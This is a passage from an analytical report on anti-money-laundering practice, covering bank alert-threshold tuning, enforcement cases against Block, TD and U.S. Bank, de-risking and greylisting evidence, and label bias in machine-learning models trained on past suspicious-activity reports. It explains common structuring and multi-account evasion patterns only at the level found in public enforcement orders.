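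The Block case is weak evidence of deliberate metric gaming. Its backlog looked bad however it was counted, and the regulator did not accuse it of choosing its bitcoin alert thresholds to reduce work. Individual wallets' low exposure levels and individual accounts' spending within their limits looked reassuring, but they hid payments to wallets with some link to terrorism and people who controlled hundreds of accounts at once.

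Examiners found these problems in two routine examinations. Block paid New York $40 million and accepted an independent monitor for at least a year. The penalty also covered failures in Block's cybersecurity and in what it told customers. Other states imposed a separate $80 million penalty, according to *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*, a release from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors.

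### How customers stay under the line

Some customers use structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 limit for a currency transaction report. A launderer with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day would trigger a report, because the bank must add them together.

To catch structuring, a bank needs a second threshold below the first, such as the rule that the café owner triggered with three legitimate deposits between $5,000 and $10,000. A launderer who knows the rule can avoid it by depositing $4,900 at a time. The bank could lower the $5,000 minimum to $4,000, but it would then raise alerts on many more cafés, and the launderer could switch to even smaller deposits.

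Launderers can also divide the money among accounts. In a funnel account, several people pay in cash at branches in one region, often in amounts below $10,000, and someone soon withdraws it in another. TD customers withdrew hundreds of millions of dollars from cash machines in Latin America and the Caribbean. Colombia accounted for nearly half of one $750 million sample. TD had switched off two rules for detecting funnel accounts in 2013 because of poor data. Staff knew these rules had produced SARs that helped the police, but their requests to restore one failed.

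Cash App's customers did much the same with a limit of $1,000 over 30 days on accounts whose owners had not fully proved their identity. Block did not limit how many such accounts a person could open, so anyone with enough bank cards, email addresses and phone numbers could multiply the allowance. NYDFS cites one SAR that covered $1.6 million, 91 people and 16,811 accounts. This works out to about 185 accounts per person and $95 per account, so the typical account would have looked harmless on its own.

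Structuring also gives banks a reason to test below the line. Activity just under a threshold should be slightly less suspicious than activity just over it if nobody is trying to avoid the threshold. But when launderers know or guess where it is, some keep their activity below it, which can make activity just under the threshold more suspicious than activity just over it. A threshold that worked well when the bank chose it may therefore stop working even if the software does not change.

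### When is tuning legitimate?

Every bank has a limited number of analysts, and if it never raised a threshold, they would have more alerts than they could review. At TD, a consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers. The bank's monitoring produced too many alerts on some activity, while most activity was not monitored at all. Raising some thresholds while adding rules for cheques and electronic transfers would have been good tuning. Some of TD's staff proposed something similar for cash machines, which was to update the list of countries and change another setting to keep the number of alerts manageable.

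Reviewing only the 4,000 riskiest alerts can be legitimate too. If the scores are reasonably accurate, this is the best use of a fixed number of analysts. But the bank also chooses how many analysts to employ. U.S. Bank limited its monitoring to fit its existing staff, even though its tests showed that half the sampled activity warranted a report. If half of an extra analyst's cases would lead to SARs, the bank has too few analysts, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

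FinCEN states that tuning should in theory account for both false positives and missed suspicious activity. This helps distinguish honest adjustments from those made to suit the bank. In an honest adjustment, the bank estimates how much suspicious activity it will miss, and reverses the change if a test shows that it misses too much. For instance, a bank that drops 6,000 alerts and finds one reportable case in a sample of 200 of them would have a fair argument for keeping the new setting. If it found seven, it would have to explain why saving two analysts' work justified missing about 200 cases.

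The motive is harder to judge than the method, because a bank may want to save money whether it is removing worthless alerts or suppressing useful ones. Stopping the tests is better evidence of motive. A bank that wants to remove worthless alerts has good reason to keep checking that they are worthless, and checking costs little compared with the work saved by removing them.

### How common is the gaming?

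The three cases show that large firms can fail for years to examine much of what they should monitor. They don't show how many other firms do the same, because these three became public only after something had gone badly wrong.

Enforcement is also more likely when there is good written evidence. Investigators could prove that U.S. Bank knew about its missed cases because its staff had counted them and written memos about the results. A bank that never tested below the line would have no such records, so a prosecutor would find it harder to prove that it knew. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing, which may be the most harmful incentive in the system. The worst banks could therefore be missing from the published cases.

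The orders are settlements, which authorities write to justify a penalty and firms sign to end a dispute. They quote the most damaging emails and seldom describe the rules that worked. The figures on unmonitored transactions and late SARs are fairly reliable because the firms' own records can confirm them, but the accounts of motive deserve more caution.

Alert caps may not have been unique to U.S. Bank. FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry that it considered caps based on staff numbers reckless, which suggests it had seen the practice before. Regulators could estimate how common caps are by running the same below-the-line test at randomly chosen banks.

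### Too many reports and too few

All three firms reported too little or too late, which seems to contradict the complaint that banks report too much. One explanation is that a bank's mistake depends on the fines it expects. In Takáts's model, a bank that expects low fines saves on monitoring, while one that fears very high fines reports everything. TD had already paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to file reports on a Ponzi scheme, which was evidently not enough to change its behaviour.

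The same bank can raise too few alerts and also file too many reports. Analysts file defensively because closing an alert without filing a report leaves a record that someone may later hold against the bank. There is no such record if the software never raised the alert. The easiest way for a bank to protect itself is therefore to raise few alerts and readily file reports on those.

Suppose the bank with the tight setting reviews its 4,000 alerts, reports the 400 cases that warrant it and reports 600 others to be safe. It files 1,000 reports in total, an alert yield of 25%. A bank with the loose setting and careful analysts files 600 reports, a yield of 6%. The first bank looks more vigilant on both measures, but it catches 400 of the 1,000 reportable cases, while the second catches 600.

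U.S. Bank's records partly fit this pattern. The Justice Department noted that the number of SARs was rising significantly in 2009, while the caps were in force and staff were already overstretched. But the bank was growing, and nothing in the case suggests that those SARs were needless. The case shows that a bank can file more reports while suppressing alerts, but it doesn't establish whether fear contributed to the increase.

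If this pattern is common, heavier fines for missed cases could make it worse, because they would encourage analysts to report even more of the 4,000 customers with alerts. The fines would help with the 6,000 dropped alerts only if the bank expected someone to check activity below the alert threshold.

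## Why do banks drop whole groups of customers, and does it reduce crime?

De-risking means refusing or dropping a whole class of customers instead of judging them one by one. This is often cheaper than monitoring risky customers, because a bank has no alerts to review or reports to file on people who are not its customers. Rosenberg (2023), speaking for the US Treasury in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, called de-risking inconsistent with the "risk-based approach" behind American and international AML rules. Under that approach, a bank should spend more effort on its riskier customers and less on the rest.

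### The bank's sum

Suppose an account earns a bank $200 a year and costs $150 a year to monitor. Each year, the customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of involving the bank in a laundering case that costs it $1 million, an expected cost of $100. An extra check, such as a visit to the customer's premises, would halve that risk but cost $60.

| | Keep, no extra check | Keep, with extra check | Close the account |
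|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Monitoring | −$150 | −$150 | $0 |
| Extra check | $0 | −$60 | $0 |
| Expected penalty | −$100 | −$50 | $0 |
| Result | −$50 | −$60 | $0 |

Write *r* for the revenue, *m* for the cost of monitoring, *F* for the penalty and *p* for its probability. The check costs *k* and lowers the probability to *q*. The most the bank can expect from keeping the account is

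r − m − min(pF, k + qF),

and it closes the account if this is negative.

A heavier penalty does not help the customer. If it triples to $3 million, the check becomes worthwhile, cutting the bank's loss from $250 to $160, but closing the account cuts the loss to zero. If the penalty falls below $500,000, the bank keeps the customer and skips the check. Regulators want the bank to keep the customer and do the check, but with these numbers no penalty achieves that, because the check costs $60 and the account earns only $50 after monitoring.

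Across 10,000 such customers, the bank can expect about one costly case a year. If it could reliably identify that customer by spending less than $50 on checking each of the 10,000, it would gain by keeping the other 9,999. It excludes them all because it cannot tell them apart that cheaply.

The sum also favours large customers over safe ones. Suppose a property company carries ten times the risk but earns the bank $2,000 a year. After $150 for monitoring and an expected penalty of $1,000, the bank still makes $850, so it keeps the property company and drops the safer customer. The sum doesn't include what the closure costs the customer. A small importer might lose thousands of dollars in trade when the bank closes its account to save $50.

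Real checks can cost far more than the business they protect. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, cite a British bank's figures on correspondent banking, in which one bank holds deposits and makes international payments for a bank abroad. Such a relationship typically cost no more than £2,400 to maintain, but enhanced checks could add between £7,000 and £20,000. Collin and colleagues also cite an estimate that a firm's losses from a damaged reputation can be more than seven times the regulatory fine, so *F* may be much larger than the fine alone.

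### Is the reason profit or regulation?

In April 2023 the Treasury published a strategy on de-risking that Congress had ordered. According to Rosenberg, it concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. The law firm Davis Polk objected that this played down the government's role, because compliance costs and the fear of enforcement make many of these accounts unprofitable.

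In the worked example, both descriptions are correct. The bank closes the account because it loses money, and the loss comes from the $250 cost of monitoring and expected penalties. The Treasury did count compliance costs among the things that affect profitability, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis, but it matters for policy. The government can do little if banks are making ordinary commercial choices, which is roughly what the strategy concluded, but it could reduce costs that come from rules and examinations.

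Surveys of banks that closed correspondent accounts show the same ambiguity. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) cites a 2017 survey in which about 40% of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and about 22% cited compliance or reputation. A bank that left a country because the checks cost too much could honestly have chosen any of these answers.

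*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) instead surveyed the banks that had lost correspondents. Of 131 banks invited, 91 replied, from 28 economies in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, North Africa and nearby regions. The most common explanation, at 37%, was too little business to justify the cost of extra checks, and 32% blamed stricter enforcement of AML rules. Only 3% considered lower demand from their own customers an important reason. Banks that have lost a correspondent would rather blame foreign regulators than their own poor controls, but their answers about demand are more reliable because they know whether their customers still want to send money abroad.

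### Who loses an account?

After the attacks of September 2001, American banks came to see embassies, charities and money services businesses (which include firms that send money abroad for migrants) as too risky or too costly, according to Thomson Reuters. They later came to see correspondent banks the same way. According to Davis Polk, the Treasury's strategy concentrates on small and medium-sized money services businesses, non-profit organisations working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through their correspondents. Two of these three groups are defined partly by small size or low payment volume, as we would expect from the bank's calculation.

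Banks sometimes drop customers linked to a particular country. TXF News reports that the Merchants Bank of California, which specialised in money transfers, announced it would close the accounts of all its Somali-American transfer companies. Remittances made up about 35% of Somalia's GDP, so the decision also affected families who had never dealt with the bank. Even if the bank did not intend to discriminate, dropping every company that serves one community affects that community in much the same way as deliberate discrimination.

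GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) measured how common such decisions were near the Mexican border, where cash and cross-border trade make laundering a particular concern. GAO surveyed 406 banks about 2014 to 2016, including all 115 that operated in the border region, with a weighted response rate of 46.5%. An estimated 80% of the border banks had closed accounts for reasons related to AML risk. About three-quarters limited or refused accounts for money services businesses, and a similar share did so for foreign businesses.

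| Reason, and what the bank did | Share of border banks citing it | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Closed accounts after filing SARs on them | 93% | 84–97% |
| Closed accounts because customers did not answer questions adequately | 80% | 69–89% |
| Closed accounts because of the reputational risk of the customer type | 68% | 55–79% |
| Refused or limited a customer type outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% | 79–94% |
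| Refused or limited a customer type that drew closer regulatory oversight | 80% | 69–89% |
| Refused or limited a customer type whose AML risk it could not manage | 69% | 57–79% |

A bank could give several reasons, so the shares do not add up to 100%. The first two reasons concern the conduct of individual customers, and GAO considered many of those closures consistent with the purpose of the law. The fifth is the clearest sign of de-risking, because it concerns the attention a type of customer attracts from the regulator. One bank stopped serving money services businesses because it wanted to look good to its regulator and saw "very little reward" in serving them. Another stayed out of a border town because a penalty for failures there could be large enough to close the bank.

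Banks away from the border behaved similarly. Among them, an estimated 74% of those that limited or refused high-risk businesses cited closer oversight, and 70% limited or refused accounts for money services businesses.

These percentages count banks, so a bank that closed one account counts as much as one that closed thousands. The banks that supplied numbers for 2016 reported closing 45,693 personal accounts for AML reasons. Two very large banks made most of the closures, which amounted to less than 0.5% of those banks' accounts. De-risking is therefore rare among customers in general, but it can still shut out most of a small group, such as money transmitters, without much effect on the overall rate.

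### How a cautious report can close an account

Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after filing a set number of SARs, which ranged from one to four. Two others automatically reviewed the account at that point. Some bankers told GAO they had filed SARs to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious.

Together, these two practices can lead a bank to close an innocent customer's account. Suppose an analyst thinks the café owner's cash deposits are probably harmless but reports them to be safe. The deposits continue, so the bank reports them again, and after the third report it closes her account, as its policy requires. No one at the bank has concluded that she was laundering money. The second and third reports add little evidence because they describe the same behaviour as the first, but under the policy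 they count as new evidence.

Her next bank may see only that she lost her previous account. Defensive filing can therefore harm customers as well as waste investigators' time. The argument that a needless report does almost no harm also fails at such a bank, at least for the customer.

### What happens to payments when a country looks risky?

Surveys record the motives banks report, but they cannot show what would have happened without the pressure. The best causal studies use sudden changes in how risky a place or a bank appears. One example is greylisting, in which the Financial Action Task Force publicly names countries that have weak AML controls and have agreed to fix them. Greylisting does not itself restrict payments, so an abrupt fall in payments after it suggests banks are reacting to the label.

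Collin and colleagues studied greylisting with monthly data from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for most cross-border payments. The data covered more than 200 countries from 2004 to mid-2014. In simplified form, they estimated

log(expected payments) = country effect + month effect + country trend + βG,

where *G* is 1 while a country is on the list and 0 otherwise. The first three terms allow for the size of the country, worldwide changes and the country's own steady growth or decline. For payments received, β was about −0.087, which means a fall of about 8%. Across their main estimates, the fall ranged from 7 to 10%.

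The researchers found no consistent change in the payments that greylisted countries sent. This is puzzling if the aim is to keep dirty money out of the international system, since laundered money leaving a risky country should be at least as great a concern as money entering it. The mildest level of listing had much the same effect as the next level, although only the next level came with calls for closer checks. The fall in payments to these countries came mainly from countries with weaker AML controls, not from the United States or others with strong controls. The researchers suggest that banks in countries with weaker controls may find it harder to check customers cheaply, which fits the idea that banks exclude customers who are expensive to check.

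There are reasons to be cautious about the 8%. The study counts payments, not their value, so combining ten small transfers into one would look like a 90% fall. In some versions of the analysis, greylisted countries already had different trends before they were listed, so the researchers prefer the version that accounts for country trends. They also found no robust effect on trade, aid or recorded remittances.

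Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a similar pattern in the value of money flows. They used machine learning to choose, from a large set of economic indicators, those needed for a fair comparison between listed and unlisted periods, and found that inflows of banking and investment money fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication, reasoning that a country's real laundering risk does not change overnight, and found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the listing date.

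For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, the first range means a loss of $130 million to $260 million each quarter. Outflows again changed less, and less consistently. When countries left the list, they recovered only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks cut relationships faster than they can rebuild them. Earlier studies, which mostly used annual data, often found little or no effect, so the size of the effect remains open to dispute. But two different kinds of data now show that incoming money falls more than outgoing money.

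### What happens to firms when a bank loses its correspondent?

In June 2014 the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for such costs. Many banks concluded that international payments had become riskier, and cut their correspondent relationships. Because the fine was for breaking sanctions rather than for money laundering, AML rules only partly explain these cuts.

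Borchert and colleagues studied how these cuts affected exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They asked 23 local banks when they had lost correspondents, and compared exporters in towns where a bank branch had lost one with similar exporters in towns where none yet had. The matched sample contained 23,751 firms. Their main method found no significant differences between the two groups' trends before the losses, which supports the comparison, although a second method found small ones.

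Firms in the affected towns became 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35 points less likely four years later. Two years after the loss, their export revenue was 53% below that of the comparison firms. They replaced some of the lost revenue with domestic sales, but total revenue still fell, and after four years they employed about 12% fewer people.

These effects are surprisingly large, given that a bank might have lost only one correspondent. A later version of the work, which Borchert and De Haas summarise in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), matched each firm to its own main bank instead of to its town. In that version, the likelihood of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 after four years. The long-run estimate is a little over half the earlier one, so the direction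 of the effect is more certain than its size. Smaller and younger firms suffered most, as did clients of banks that had few correspondents to begin with.

The study matters because the exporters had done nothing to attract suspicion. A furniture maker lost her foreign customers because a correspondent bank in New York or Frankfurt had decided that her bank in Croatia was not worth the trouble.

### Do the payments stop or just move?

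When a bank drops a customer, her payments can stop, move to another bank or move to a channel that nobody monitors closely. There is some evidence for each outcome.

Worldwide, most payments seem to have moved to other banks. Rice and von Peter found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments continued to rise. The number of country pairs with a direct link fell from about 10,800 to 9,800. Payments to a country that lost a direct link could usually still go through banks in other countries, and few countries lost access completely. But each additional bank in the chain takes a fee and may know less about the original customer. Borchert and colleagues surveyed local banks, and those that kept their access reported that its cost had risen by an average of 35% between 2017 and 2019.

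The exporters' lost sales suggest that some lawful payments did stop. If firms could easily have switched to another bank in the same town, the effect on the town's average exporter would have been small. Collin and colleagues also found no robust evidence that payments to greylisted countries were rerouted through third countries. But their data show only one leg of each payment's route, so they could have missed some rerouting.

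The movement of money to less closely watched channels is the hardest to measure, because those channels keep poor records. A family can send cash with a traveller or use an unregistered money transmitter, and neither transfer will appear in SWIFT data. Rosenberg stated that de-risking drives activity out of the regulated system, and GAO warned Congress that channels outside the banks are generally less transparent and more exposed to laundering. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with an estimate of how much money has moved.

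### Does exclusion reduce crime?

An invented example shows why it matters where dropped customers go. Suppose a group of customers includes 10 launderers, and their bank recognises and reports four of them. The bank then drops the whole group. Five of the launderers move to another bank that is equally good at spotting them, four switch to cash couriers and one gives up.

| | Before exclusion | After exclusion |
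|---|---:|---:|
| Active launderers | 10 | 9 |
| Reported to the authorities | 4 | 2 |
| Active and unreported | 6 | 7 |
| Unreported at the original bank | 6 | 0 |

Laundering falls by a tenth, but the police learn of half as many launderers as before. The original bank no longer has any laundering in this group because it no longer serves them. If the cash couriers charged so much that five launderers gave up, crime might fall noticeably. The outcome depends on how easily criminals can find alternatives compared with honest customers. Criminals may find them more easily, because they have more money at stake and fewer scruples about breaking rules.

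None of the studies of account closures or greylisting measures the effect on crime. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern financial flows, not whether AML rules reduce crime. The nearest evidence is Fracassi and Roukny's *No Country for Dirty Money?*, which uses the staggered timing of the Financial Action Task Force's country assessments to estimate their effects. The assessments increased detected laundering cases by 37% but had no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking.

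That study tests stronger AML standards, which include better policing and supervision as well as any exclusion of customers. Detected cases could rise because the authorities looked harder, even if the amount of laundering stayed the same. The standards might also affect trafficking too little or too slowly to show in the data. Still, if the whole package has no visible effect on the underlying crimes, account closures alone are unlikely to have one.

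Stronger standards also reduced trade between countries by 4%, mostly in goods that launderers can use to disguise payments, for example by overstating a price on an invoice. The rules may have stopped some laundering through trade, or banks may have avoided honest firms that deal in those goods. Either would reduce trade in the same goods, so the type of goods doesn't show which happened.

### The political dispute over debanking

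Politicians and campaigners often call an unwanted closure "debanking", especially when they suspect that the bank disliked the customer's views. Executive Order 14331 of August 2025, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", aims to prohibit closures based on political, social or religious views. De-risking and political debanking can look identical to the customer, who receives a short letter with no explanation. But they need different remedies, because a ban on political discrimination doesn't help a money transmitter whose account loses the bank $50 a year.

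GAO's survey cannot show how often politics plays a part, because it covered only closures and refusals related to AML risk. Of the border banks that closed accounts, 68% gave "reputational risk" as a reason, which is the answer most likely to conceal other motives. Bankers mentioned gambling and marijuana businesses as examples. A bank might fear that such customers will attract launderers or that other customers will object to them, or its managers might disapprove of them. The survey also covers 2014 to 2016, long before the order, so it is weak evidence about recent closures. To separate the motives, someone would have to review a random sample of closure files and compare the stated reasons with how the bank treated similar customers.

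In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators addressed banks' silence about account closures in a joint statement on SAR confidentiality. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) links the statement to the executive order and to complaints about payments fraud. Under the statement, banks may discuss the underlying facts and transactions with a customer, even if a shrewd customer could guess from them that the bank had filed a SAR. For instance, a bank could tell the café owner that her pattern of cash deposits was the problem, and she could then bring her till records.

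The statement allows banks to explain but does not require them to. It changes no legal requirements and does not guarantee protection to banks that follow it (a "safe harbour"). A cautious lawyer may therefore still recommend the short letter, since only revealing too much risks breaking the law.

SAR secrecy is also a poor reason for banks to stay silent when they exclude whole groups. A bank that has decided to serve no money transmitters can say so without revealing anything about a particular customer. Saying so would help to separate the two disputes, because a transmitter would know that the bank had rejected it for its line of business and not for its owner's opinions.

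### What the banks say in reply

Banks reply that some groups do carry more risk, and Rice and von Peter's results give this considerable support. Countries that the Financial Action Task Force had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents, and more corrupt countries also lost more. Countries with growing economies and trade lost fewer. Rice and von Peter conclude that the retreat was not indiscriminate, and describe part of it as an intended result of the effort to clean up international finance.

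A bank can correctly identify high-risk countries and still treat most of the people in them unfairly. In the invented bank described at the start, launderers held 0.05% of accounts. In a group with ten times that rate, 199 out of 200 customers would be innocent. The higher rate is a good reason to look more closely at the group, but by itself it is weak evidence about any one member.

Banks say they lack the resources to look closely at each customer. To serve a money transmitter properly, a bank has to examine the transmitter's AML procedures and visit its premises, and several border banks told GAO that they didn't have the staff. One had dropped used-clothing wholesalers because their customers crossed from Mexico and paid cash for pallets of clothes, and the bank could not trace where the money came from. It would be harsh to call this prejudice. The Treasury's definition of de-risking,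 as Davis Polk explain, excludes "considered, risk-based decisions". A small bank that has studied a business and concluded that it does not have the means to serve it could fairly claim to have made such a decision, though the business still loses its account.

Some banks could charge risky customers more instead of dropping them. In the first example, an extra fee of $60 a year would turn the loss of $50 into a profit of $10. But a launderer would pay the fee more readily than an honest shopkeeper, so the bank might end up with a riskier group than before. A fee also cannot protect a bank from a penalty large enough to close it.

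The banks also argue that they are private businesses and don't owe everyone an account. This is reasonable if a customer refused by one bank can go to another. But other banks face similar costs, the same regulator and the same fear of fines, so they are likely to refuse the customer too. Bankers told GAO that many banks along the border stopped serving cross-border businesses after the authorities penalised HSBC in 2012. Each bank's decision may have been defensible, but together they left importers in border towns with fewer banks that would take their deposits.

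## What does a model learn from past reports?

If a bank trains a machine-learning model on its own records, the bank's habits can outlast the rules and staff that produced them. Such a model finds patterns in past examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Each example needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In AML, the label is usually whether the bank filed a SAR.

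A model trained on past reports predicts what the bank would report, which is not quite the same as who is laundering money. Some past reports were defensive, and some launderers were never reported because an alert threshold was too high to flag them. A group that the bank stopped serving years ago does not appear in recent data.

### Why not train on convictions?

A conviction would be a better label than a SAR. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) explain in *Beyond Defensive Reporting* that researchers typically use SARs because court-confirmed cases are rare. Banks also seldom learn the outcome of a report. *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that a launderer can even be labelled innocent because the monitoring system misses him or an analyst wrongly closes his case.

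Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, defend the use of reports on legal grounds. By law, a bank must decide which transactions are suspicious, so whether a court later convicts anyone is "in principle not relevant" to the bank. This is a fair description of the bank's duty, but a model judged against reports scores well by agreeing with the bank's analysts, even when they are wrong.

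How much harm this does depends on how the errors are spread. Write *g* for the chance that a certain type of customer is a launderer, and *s* for the chance that the bank reviews her. If analysts report a share *t* of the launderers they review and a share *f* of the innocent customers, the chance that she is reported is

s × [f + (t − f)g].

Suppose *t* is 80% and *f* is 5%. Among reviewed customers, a type with a 50% chance of laundering has a 42.5% chance of being reported, and a type with a 1% chance of laundering has a 5.75% chance. A model trained on these reports would greatly overstate the risk of the safer type, but it would still rank the two correctly. Defensive reports therefore don't have to ruin a model, as long as analysts file them evenly across customers.

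Reviewing some groups more often than others is worse, because it can reverse the model's ranking. Suppose 1% of the bank's shopkeepers and 2% of its consultants are laundering money, and the bank reviews 20% of the shopkeepers but 5% of the consultants. A shopkeeper then has a 1.15% chance of being reported and a consultant a 0.33% chance. The model ranks shopkeepers well above consultants, although consultants are twice as likely to be laundering.

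The bank could remove *s* by training only on customers it has reviewed, and then using the model to score everyone. Jensen and Iosifidis set out two conditions for this to work. First, among customers with the same features, those who triggered an alert must be just as likely to deserve a report as those who didn't. This fails if tellers raise alerts about things missing from the model's data, such as a customer seeming nervous. Second, every type of customer who might deserve a report must have some chance of triggering an alert. This fails at a bank like TD, whose software ignored most domestic electronic transfers, because a model cannot learn what a suspicious transfer looks like if nobody has ever reviewed one.

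### Two early models

Jullum and colleagues ran one of the first published tests on a large set of real bank data. They used transactions from April 2014 to December 2016 at DNB, Norway's largest bank.

| What happened to the transaction | Number | Label |
|---|---:|---|
| Raised no alert (random sample) | 16,192 | Legitimate |
| Raised an alert, dismissed after a brief check | 14,932 | Legitimate |
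| Raised an alert, dismissed after a full investigation | 1,260 | Legitimate |
| Reported to the authorities | 750 | Suspicious |

The researchers used gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model had about 1,100 variables on the sender, the receiver and their last two months of payments. Some of these recorded how often the same people's earlier transactions had led to an alert or a report, so a needless report could raise a customer's score for years.

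They trained the model on transactions up to June 2016 and tested it on the next six months, which included 147 reported transactions. Given a random reported transaction and a random unreported one, the model scores the reported one higher 90.7% of the time. This measure is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. The bank could find 95% of the reported transactions by checking 36% fewer transactions than under its existing rules, or 80% of them by checking 51% fewer.

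The comparison favours the rules in one respect. Every reported transaction in the data had first raised an alert, so the rules have perfect recall by definition. If the model had flagged a launderer whom the rules missed, that would have counted as a false alarm.

The comparison favours the model in another respect. About half of the test transactions had raised an alert, whereas hardly any do at a real bank. Wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary transactions would add only 24 false alerts to the test, but 10,000 per million ordinary transactions in production. Jullum and colleagues expected slightly better scores in production, because ordinary transactions are easy to tell from reported ones. But the rules also flag very few ordinary transactions, so the 36% saving may not hold for a full day's payments.

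If one in 2,000 transactions without an alert involved laundering, only about eight of the 16,192 examples labelled "legitimate" would be wrong. The bigger problem is that the model gets no correctly labelled examples of schemes that the rules fail to catch. Dismissed alerts were valuable training data. When the researchers left them out, the AUC fell from 90.7% to 85.2%. They suspected that other modellers ignored dismissed alerts partly because banks did not bother to store them.

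*Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) kept the rules and added a model that sorts the alerts. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a Portuguese software company. An undisclosed bank supplied a year of data covering about 500,000 transfers that had raised alerts, across 400,000 accounts. The label recorded whether a transfer had become part of a SAR, and under 3% of the accounts were suspicious by this standard.

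The model removed 80% of the false positives and kept over 90% of the suspicious accounts. Suppose the rules raise alerts on 1,000 accounts, 30 of which deserve a report. Analysts would then review only 221 accounts and find 27 of the 30, so alert yield would rise from 3% to 12%. Only about one in 260 of the dropped alerts would have led to a report, whereas at U.S. Bank half of the sampled transactions just below the threshold led to one. On these figures, sorting alerts with a model looks like a legitimate way to save work.

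Much of the improvement came from information about whom an account deals with. With only an account's own history, the model caught close to 80% of the suspicious accounts. Simple counts of the account's counterparties, and of their counterparties, added 11.6 percentage points. A measure of how closely an account was connected to accounts the bank had already reported added 13.4 points, but the team assumed that the bank would know the outcome of every alert by the next day. With a more realistic delay of a week, the gain fell to 6.4 points. Errors in past reports also distort this measure, because a needless report on one customer makes the people she pays look more suspicious.

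The system does not cover customers who never raised an alert. Eddin and colleagues acknowledge this, saying they aimed to reduce false alarms rather than find missed cases. The blind spot can also grow, because once the bank stops reviewing the 779 low-scoring alerts, it gets no new labels for that kind of activity, and the next version of the model will have no recent examples of it to learn from. Below-the-line testing would prevent this if the bank kept it up.

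### How uneven checks turn into a risk score

Suppose a bank has two groups of 10,000 customers, each containing 100 launderers. The bank reviews 20% of group A but only 5% of group B, perhaps because of an old rule about cash. It picks customers at random within each group, and its analysts make no mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Launderers | 100 | 100 |
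| Customers reviewed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Launderers found | 20 | 5 |
| Rate according to the labels | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| Launderers missed | 80 | 95 |

The labels make group A look four times as risky as group B, although the true rate is 1% in both. If the bank divides next year's 2,500 reviews in proportion to this apparent risk, it will again review 2,000 customers in group A and 500 in group B. It will again find about 20 launderers in group A and 5 in group B, so the new data will seem to confirm the model.

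A bank that trusts the model more might spend all 2,500 reviews on group A. It would find 25 launderers there and none in group B, which would then look clean. The total is 25 either way, so the bank would see no drop in its results. But launderers in group B would go undetected, and every innocent customer questioned about her money would come from group A.

In this example the bank could correct the error by dividing the number of launderers it found by the number of reviews. It found 20 in 2,000 reviews of group A and 5 in 500 reviews of group B, which is 1% in each group. Statisticians make the same correction within a model by giving more weight to reviewed cases that had a low chance of review. Each launderer found in group A counts as 5 and each one found in group B counts as 20, so the estimate for each group is 100 launderers. This method can't correct the estimate for a group with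 no reviews, because it has no reviewed cases to weight.

Real banks review customers who trigger alerts rather than picking customers at random, so the share of reviews that find something depends on how good the alert rules are as well as how risky the group is. To use the correction, a bank would need to review at least a small random sample from each group.

Launderers who try harder to hide can distort the labels in the same way. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a simulation in which only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and payments from the more evasive schemes received one about half as often as the rest. A model that was especially good at catching evasive launderers would get little credit for it when scored against these labels. These shares come from the design of the simulation, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure it at any real bank.

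### An insurer that chose a different target

Goldar and colleagues wanted a model that does more than produce reports, so they worked with Fremtind Insurance, one of Norway's largest insurers, to look for claims that the company could refuse to pay. For example, someone might insure a stolen car, report damage to it and receive clean money from the insurer. An insurer is not allowed to refuse a claim on suspicion of laundering alone, because the refusal could warn the customer, but it may refuse if it also suspects insurance fraud.

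The data covered 2020 to 2025. The laundering class consisted of 148 claims that Fremtind had denied and reported to the authorities. Another 1,582 claims were classed as insurance fraud, and 1,800 fraud investigations were closed for lack of evidence. About 2.5 million claims, from 850,000 customers, were never investigated. The researchers kept one claim per customer and used 66 features that were available as soon as the customer registered the claim, so that the insurer could act before paying.

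Fremtind had investigated more claims in some periods than in others, perhaps because of staffing or regulatory pressure. A model could have learned to recognise the busy periods instead of the suspicious claims. To prevent this, the researchers removed some ordinary claims from the quiet periods.

They then trained the same kind of model with three different targets. In one version, only the laundering claims counted as positive examples. In another, every claim investigated for laundering or fraud counted. The last had four outcomes: laundering, fraud, inconclusive fraud investigation and legitimate claim.

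To compare them, they measured how many laundering cases appeared near the top of each model's ranking:

capture = 0.25 × recall at 2% + 0.50 × recall at 4% + 0.25 × recall at 6%.

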